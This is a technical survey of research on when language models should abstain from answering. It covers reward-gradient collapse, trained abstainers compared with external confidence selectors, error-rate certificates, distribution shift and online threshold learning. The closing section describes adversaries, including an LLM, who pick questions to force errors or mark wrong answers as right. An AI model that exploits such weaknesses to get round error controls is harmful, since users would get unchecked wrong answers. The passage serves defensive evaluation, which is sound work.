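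Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. Suppose an internal score $v$ sets the model's chance of answering, $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The effect of the reward on $v$ is proportional to

$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr),$$

which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Different questions share the same weights, so losses on hard questions also lower $v$ on easy ones. By the time the model has stopped answering, the reward for answering easy questions is too weak to bring it back.

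The penalty developers usually add for drifting away from the original model does not reliably prevent this. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on $v$ contains the same shrinking factor, so it fades at the same time. In their analysis, the collapse occurs only if answering every question loses points on average, questions share weights in this way, and the model can choose to abstain during training.

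Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 new questions that the model could answer, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers built the mix so that answering every question would lose points, so ordinary training data may not cause the same problem.

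GRPO, a popular training method, can also change the break-even point. It samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses abstain and one answers, that answer's rescaled score is about +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whatever the penalty $\lambda$. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the break-even chance drops from 90% to 50%.

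Che and colleagues address this by training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. One part of the reward is for right answers, and another is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. The developer applies a threshold to the confidence only when the system is in use, which moves the decision to abstain back outside the model. On the same mix of questions, this method raised coverage from 47% to about 80%.

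### Comparing methods at equal coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares trained abstention with an external selector. It begins with the problem of measuring how well a model abstains. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second gives far more right answers. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

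When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, 22.0% of its answers were wrong, compared with 35.5% under their full prompt. But the model answered 29.0% of the questions with the simple instruction and 56.4% with the full prompt. A fairer comparison for the full prompt is a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same 56.4% coverage. This gave an error rate of 32.3%, slightly lower than the full prompt's.

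A trained abstainer has a single coverage, so Zhang and colleagues set the external selector's threshold to match it. They then split the selective risk at coverage $c$ into parts:

$$R(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of answers that training corrected, minus the number it made wrong, as a share of the answers returned. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of the questions the trained model abstains on that the original model would have got wrong. A method can therefore lower the risk by answering better or by choosing better when to abstain.

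### Better answers, not better abstention

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. One of the trained methods they tested, TruthRL, uses the same rewards as Jha and colleagues.

With a reward of 0 for abstaining, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on were ones the original model would have answered incorrectly. For semantic entropy, applied to the original model at the same coverage, the corresponding figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had lower selective risk because training also improved its answers by an average of 5.1 points in $G_{\text{ans}}$.

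This suggests training a model only to give right answers and leaving abstention to an external selector, an approach Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. The table compares TAPS with TruthRL and two other trained methods. R-Tuning trains the model on examples to say when it is unsure, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Both external selectors use a probe. All figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

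| Trained method | Coverage | Its selective risk | Original model with selector | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 55.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 55.8% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 55.4% | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

TAPS clearly outperforms R-Tuning and UCPO, but its risk is only 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. That lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where the risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. The judge that graded the answers was strict. When 300 of the outputs were checked against human labels, it had rejected 25 right answers and accepted only one that wasn't right, so the true error rates are probably lower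 than those in the table.

### One model, one answer rate

The TruthRL rows also show that the reward has little effect on coverage. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increases the break-even chance from 25% to 75%, which should reduce coverage substantially. On average, coverage didn't change, and in eight of the nine combinations it varied by less than 5 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried abstention rewards close to −1 with Qwen2.5-7B. At −1, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, answering still has the higher expected reward whenever the answer has more than a 5% chance of being right, yet coverage dropped sharply. Raising the reward further changed coverage only a little, and not always in the expected direction. Jha and colleagues found that coverage varied more, so this pattern isn't universal, but they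 also needed a separate training run for each setting.

The other October study, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), tried to train one model to answer only when its confidence met a threshold $\tau$ stated in the prompt. A right answer earned $1-\tau$, a wrong one lost $\tau$, and an abstention earned 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded $\tau$. Terven and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions, varying how many responses training compared at once, whether each question appeared with several values of $\tau$, and whether the reward used the $\tau$ in the prompt.

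Raising $\tau$ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points in the two versions trained with several values of $\tau$ per question. The reward may be part of the reason, because a right answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one at every $\tau$. If none of the sampled responses to a question is an abstention, comparing them gives no information about $\tau$.

Terven and colleagues compared these models with an external selector, a copy of Qwen3-14B that they trained to predict whether an answer was right. With this selector, the same change in $\tau$ reduced coverage from about 41% to 21%. In the table, coverage is the average over both values of $\tau$ and three training runs, and selective risk is calculated from the pooled answers.

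| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Natural Questions: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with $\tau$ in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Four trained versions | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | 10.0–23.4% | 48.5–58.5% |
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

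On TriviaQA, the trained selector had higher coverage and lower risk than two of the four trained versions. A third version had almost the same coverage as the selector, 31.0%, but a risk of 25.7%. The fourth answered 46.3% of the questions, so these figures don't show whether it or the selector is better. The selector also had more training data, 2,000 questions compared with 504, although each of its runs took about a third as long. Differences among the four trained versions were not consistent from run to run.

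Terven and colleagues fitted the selector's confidence to TriviaQA answers. On Natural Questions, the selector's average score was below zero, so always abstaining would have scored better. They graded by exact match, which inflates the error rates. A human review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that exact match had marked wrong. Correcting those labels hardly changed the selector's advantage over the calibrated confidence on TriviaQA.

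### Abstention tests

Some benchmarks measure abstention directly. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined parts of real names and terms into more than 60,000 concepts that don't exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and asked models about them. Any information a model gives about such a concept is made up. Gemma 3-12B failed to abstain on 73.3% of the questions, Mistral-7B on 33.9% and Llama 3.1-8B on 7.3%. Across six models, the failure rate was 16.2% when the question asked whether the concept existed and 33.4% when it asked what the concept meant. Jung and Gonen report that frontier models also fail, especially when the question presumes that the concept exists. Their tests included Google's Gemini 2.5 models from 2025.

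A model that always abstained would score perfectly on this test. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low failure rate doesn't by itself show good judgement about when to abstain.

AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Che and colleagues cite its finding that at least 33 of the more than 36 frontier models tested scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models have since replaced many of these. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a somewhat newer small model, answered 70.4% of PopQA questions in Zong and colleagues' tests when told it could say "I don't know", and 32.5% of those answers were wrong.

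### Choosing and certifying

A model that abstains by itself is simpler to run because it needs only one response per question, whereas the semantic entropy score in Zhang and colleagues' tests needed ten extra samples. A probe takes much less compute than semantic entropy, but it requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. Training a model to abstain also improves its answers, but so does training for accuracy alone. The main advantage of an external selector is that one model can serve users with different error limits. The October results favour training for accuracy and keeping the threshold outside the model when a stated error limit must be met, at least for short factual questions and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

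A developer can still certify a trained abstainer with the exact binomial bound and fresh labelled questions. Only one selector needs testing, so the bound can use all of $\delta$. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL answered 78.1% of questions with a selective risk of 15.4%. At those rates, 1,000 calibration questions would give about 121 errors in 781 answers and a 95% upper bound of about 17.8%, so the model would meet a risk limit of 20% but not one of 15%.

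If the trained model fails its test, the developer has no threshold to tighten. The developer can train several versions and test each one, but this requires a correction for multiple testing, and the versions may all have nearly the same coverage. Another option is to add an external selector that withholds some of the trained model's answers, and to certify the selector's threshold by fixed-sequence testing. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL, but without the certification step. At low coverage, the combination was sometimes better than TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA, and about equal to it on TriviaQA. The probe could only lower coverage, because the trained model had produced no answers to the questions it declined.

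## Guarantees when questions change or feedback is partial

The certificates described so far assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Suppose 90% of the answers a system returns are to easy questions, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are to hard ones, with a 20% error rate. The selective risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 3.8\%.$$

If 38 of 1,000 returned calibration answers are wrong, the exact 95% bound is just under 5%, so the system earns a 5% certificate. If the mix then reverses, the selective risk becomes

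$$0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.20 = 18.2\%,$$

although the model, the selector and the error rate on each kind of question are the same as before. Even a small change in the mix can break the certificate, because the risk passes 5% once hard questions make up more than a sixth of the returned answers.

### Unfamiliar questions and new prompts

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) made an early study of this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so its probabilities were poor confidence scores. A classifier trained to predict the model's errors did better. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions with the classifier and 48% with the model's probabilities.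 Including some unfamiliar questions in the classifier's training data helped, even if they came from a different source than the test questions. The classifier improved the ranking of answers by confidence, but the 80% accuracy was measured, not guaranteed.

Someone who knows how the mix of questions has changed can reweight the calibration answers. In the example, each hard answer would count nine times and each easy one a ninth, which gives the correct 18.2%. But this estimate depends almost entirely on the 100 hard answers, so it is only about as precise as one from 123 unweighted answers. Reweighting also assumes that the error rate on each kind of question stays the same. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, point out that this assumption fails when developers keep training a model during use, because the same question can then get a different answer.

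A new prompt can have the same effect. Salem and colleagues certified a confidence threshold for Qwen3-4B on science questions with a 10% limit on the error rate, then asked the model to reason step by step. With the old threshold, coverage fell from 87% to 67%, but the error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3% because the same confidence score now meant a higher chance of error. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, with coverage at 36%. A third prompt, in formal academic language, barely changed the error rate.

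They also tested a threshold from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, on the science questions in ARC Challenge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the questions, and the other two models answered none. Twenty-five new labels were too few to certify any threshold at a 10% limit. Llama's coverage was 56% with 100 new labels and 70% with 500. Pooling those 500 with the old labels reduced coverage to 42%, so here it was better to discard the old calibration data.

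### Groups hidden by an average

In the opening example, a system certified at an average error rate of 5% has a 20% error rate on hard questions, even if the mix of questions never changes. If the hard questions come mainly from patients with rare diseases, those patients get a wrong answer one time in five.

Limiting the selective risk within each group would protect these patients. It would also keep the certificate valid when the mix of groups changes, because if every group's risk is at most $\alpha$, so is the risk of any mixture of them. This works only for groups chosen in advance, and only while the risk within each group stays the same.

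Each group needs its own labelled answers. Salem and colleagues reduce this problem by arranging the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups below.

1. Divide $\delta$ equally among the groups in the tree.
2. For each of the narrowest groups, find the most permissive threshold that passes the exact binomial bound.
3. Set aside the calibration questions that these thresholds answer, and calibrate the next broader group on the rest.
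4. For a new question, try the threshold of its narrowest group first, then those of the broader groups. Abstain if the answer passes none of them.

The broader groups pool data from groups that are too small to certify alone. On ARC, the tree had five groups, so each was tested at a significance level of $0.05/5 = 0.01$. At that level, a threshold needed at least 44 accepted answers to meet a 10% error limit, even if none of them were wrong. A group with 30 calibration questions could therefore never pass by itself, but its questions could still be answered using the broader group's threshold.

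Pooling also weakens the guarantee for these small groups. Suppose the broader threshold accepts 200 easy answers with 4 errors and 20 hard ones with 6 errors. The pool's error rate is 4.5%, but 30% of the hard answers are wrong. The theorem limits the risk only for the pool as a whole, so a small group's error rate can exceed that limit.

The version Salem and colleagues tested reuses the same calibration answers at every level of the tree, which adds some slack to the proof. Using separate answers for each level removes this slack, but it lowered coverage on ARC by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

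### What the group thresholds achieved

ARC has no subject labels, so Salem and colleagues divided its questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's confidence. The table shows averages over 500 random splits with a 10% limit.

| Model | One threshold: coverage | Error rate | Tree of groups: coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
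| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

With one threshold, the overall error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the splits, although the method should allow this at most 5% of the time. The uncorrected search over 100 thresholds and the design of the test are more likely causes than the small calibration sets that Salem and colleagues blame, because an exact bound already accounts for the size of those sets. Each split divides the same questions in half, so when the calibration half has few errors, the test half has more.

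With the tree, the overall error rate never exceeded the limit for Qwen or Llama. The error rate of the worst difficulty group exceeded it in 1.0% of splits for Qwen and 2.2% for Llama. With one threshold, the worst group's error rate exceeded the limit in 70% to 96% of splits, depending on the model and the mix of questions.

Most of this protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold to match the tree's coverage, the worst group exceeded the limit in 1.0% of splits for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama, nearly the same rates as with the tree. The tree's advantage is that it finds a suitable coverage by itself, whereas the matched threshold was set using the tree's coverage.

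Separate thresholds helped more clearly in the test with a changed mix, mentioned in the first section. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. With one threshold, Qwen's overall error rate averaged 9.9% and exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, although the paper's introduction describes this result as a failure within groups. With a separate threshold for each difficulty group, the overall rate never exceeded the limit. Because the model's own confidence defined the groups, they repeated the test with difficulty defined by another model. The overall rate then exceeded the limit in 31% of trials with one threshold and 2% with separate thresholds.

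Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions, and under a 10% error limit they answered none of them, with or without the tree.

### Learning from feedback on returned answers

A system could also adjust its threshold while people use it. But users can mark only the answers they see, so nobody learns whether a withheld answer was right. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine they played.

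*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proposes a method for this setting that doesn't assume a fixed distribution of questions. The system draws a threshold at random before each question, favouring thresholds that have done well so far. Whoever chooses the questions may react to everything the system has done, but can't foresee the next draw.

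Each mark from a user gives information about many thresholds. If an answer scores 0.8 and the user marks it wrong, every threshold up to 0.8 would have made the same mistake. If the system abstains, every threshold above the answer's score would have abstained too. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, sharing feedback reduces the theoretical bound on the learning error by a factor of about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32.

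Suppose the system has seen $T$ questions and returned $N_T$ answers, of which $W_T$ were wrong. The cumulative violation of the target is

$$W_T - \alpha N_T.$$

With a 10% target, 660 errors in 6,000 returned answers give a violation of 60.

To bound this number, Lee and colleagues use regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. Their loss is close to the rejection loss with $c = \alpha$, plus a small extra charge for abstaining that encourages coverage. Ignoring that charge, a threshold that always abstains has a total loss of $\alpha T$. The best threshold can't do worse, so

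$$W_T + \alpha(T - N_T) \le \alpha T + \text{regret}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad W_T - \alpha N_T \le \text{regret}.$$

Unlike the excess rejection loss in training, the regret has a known bound of roughly $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on the violation per question shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of questions quadruples.

The bound is still loose for realistic numbers of questions. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 questions, 80% coverage and 95% confidence, the formula allows the selective risk to exceed the target by about 9 percentage points. Reducing this excess to 1 percentage point would take about 2.5 million questions.

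In the experiments, the error rate was usually much closer to the target than this. Lee and colleagues used 60,000 questions, a mix of TriviaQA questions and harder ones from Natural Questions, with a 10% target. A small language model marked the answers in place of users, and its marks agreed with human labels on about 92% of a separate set of answers. When 20% of the questions were the harder kind, GPT-5.4's error rate was 7.0%. When 80% were, it was 13.8% with the two kinds mixed throughout and 11.1% with all the harder questions at the end. Across the different mixes, the error rate was roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, so with this method too, the average can obscure a high error rate on one group of questions.

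### Good periods can pay for bad ones

The bound applies to the error rate over the whole run of questions, not over any one day or week. Suppose a system returns 9,000 answers with a 5% error rate, then 1,000 with a 55% error rate. It has made 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers, which meets the 10% target. The method would probably become stricter during the bad period, but the theorem doesn't establish how quickly.

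The error rate is also not controlled at the start, because the system has to return some wrong answers to learn which thresholds are unsafe. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, GPT-5.4's error rate was still about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

Khosravi and Huo consider a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. The limit must hold for this hospital's own questions at every moment, not just on average over a long period. Recomputing the ordinary binomial bound after every answer would again give the bound repeated chances to fail.

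Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, keeps a running total for each threshold that works like a gambler's money. The total starts at 1, and the gambler repeatedly bets that the threshold is safe. If the size of the bet is $\lambda$, each answer that the threshold would return multiplies the total by

$$1 + \lambda\alpha \ \text{ if it is right}, \qquad 1 - \lambda(1-\alpha) \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

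With a 30% limit and a bet of 0.5, a right answer multiplies the total by 1.15 and a wrong one by 0.65. If the threshold's true risk is at or above the limit, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$ by Ville's inequality. The hospital can therefore check after every answer without further correction.

The method still corrects for trying several thresholds. With 15 thresholds and $\delta = 0.1$, the basic version certifies a threshold when that threshold's total reaches 300, and uses the most permissive one certified so far.

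Certification can be slow when the error limit is low. The method sets its bets from the error rate so far, and it needs about 35 correct answers in a row for a 30% limit and about 2,060 for a 5% limit. At 5%, the exact binomial bound with the same $\delta$ per threshold needs 112. Most of the difference comes from the cautious betting rule, since always placing the largest permitted bet would take 220 correct answers. Developers can collect some of this evidence from calibration data before deployment.

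### What the deployed guarantee requires

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, that the error rate among released answers stays below $\alpha$ plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers, so it can be large at first. Even the ordinary Hoeffding margin, which applies when the error rate is checked only once, is about 11 percentage points for 100 answers at 90% confidence. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the hospital's running error rate will always stay at or below 5%.

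It also depends on several conditions:

- The model and its confidence score may change between questions, but must be fixed before the check on the current answer.
- A more permissive threshold never has a lower selective risk than a stricter one.
- A threshold that is safe stays safe.
- The automatic check runs on withheld answers as well as released ones, and its verdict defines what counts as an error.

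The reversed mix in the opening example breaks the requirement that safe thresholds stay safe. In the basic version, a threshold certified on mostly easy questions stays certified after the hard ones arrive. A second version restarts at set times, cancelling all certificates and collecting new evidence from about 100 to 400 questions. It tolerates small changes in risk between restarts, but not a sudden large one.

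The requirement did not hold in one of Khosravi and Huo's own tests, in which they retrained a mathematics model after every 100 problems. The most permissive safe threshold became stricter three times in eight rounds. The running error rate still stayed within the 40% limit in all 20 replays of the data.

Checking withheld answers takes little effort when a program can compare numbers, but much more when a doctor has to review them. Khosravi and Huo therefore offer a version that checks only a random fraction of the answers. When it checked 10%, the first certificate took about ten times as long to obtain.

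### A deliberately biased score

Khosravi and Huo also tested what happens when the confidence score is wrong. The score estimates the chance that an answer will fail the check, so a low score means high confidence. They call it a surrogate, but it is unrelated to a surrogate loss. In a simulation with a 30% limit, they added a constant to every score and ran the method 50 times for each constant, with 3,000 answers per run.

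| Added to the score | Average selective risk | Highest in any run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 11.8% | 15.2% | 33.9% |
| −0.05 | 17.5% | 22.4% | 53.7% |
| 0 | 19.1% | 24.8% | 59.8% |
| +0.05 | 19.0% | 25.7% | 60.1% |
| +0.15 | 18.7% | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The average risk was at most 19.1%, well below the limit, and the risk in any single run never exceeded 25.7%. Coverage fell when the bias made answers look safer and rose when it made them look riskier. The risk stayed low because the evidence for each threshold comes from checked answers, regardless of what the score predicts.

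This is a fairly mild test, since adding the same amount to every score hardly changes the ranking. The bias was also present from the start, so the method certified its thresholds with the biased scores. A bias that appeared after certification could be more harmful, because if every score dropped by 0.15, a certified threshold would accept riskier answers.

In another test, Khosravi and Huo rearranged medical and mathematics questions into difficult orders, such as easy ones before hard ones. The running error rate never exceeded the limit in 160 runs, partly because the method released no answers at all in nine of the 16 settings.

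### Questions chosen to cause errors

A person can also choose questions because the system is likely to get them wrong. These questions aren't independent draws from the calibration distribution, since each choice may depend on how the system answered before. A certificate for ordinary questions therefore does not bound the error rate on these questions.

Suppose a model is confidently wrong on one ordinary question in 1,000. These errors hardly affect its certified risk, and a calibration set of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Someone who finds such a question can ask it repeatedly and get a wrong answer every time. Setting a separate error limit for each group of questions doesn't help unless the developer has put questions like this in their own group and labelled enough of them.

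The online method's theorem holds even when the questions depend on the system's past decisions. Lee and colleagues tested this with an adversary, a language model that tried to cause errors over 15,000 questions. The adversary began with only hard questions, and the system abstained more often in response. The adversary then mixed questions on which GPT-5.4 was confidently wrong with easy ones on which it had low confidence. The system kept the overall error rate below its 20% target.

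That result depends on honest feedback. Someone who both chooses the questions and marks the answers can mark wrong answers as right, and the theorem limits only the share of answers marked wrong. Even if the answers are marked honestly, an attacker can harm other users by asking many hard questions. The system uses the same thresholds for everyone, so these questions can make it withhold answers that ordinary users would have found useful.
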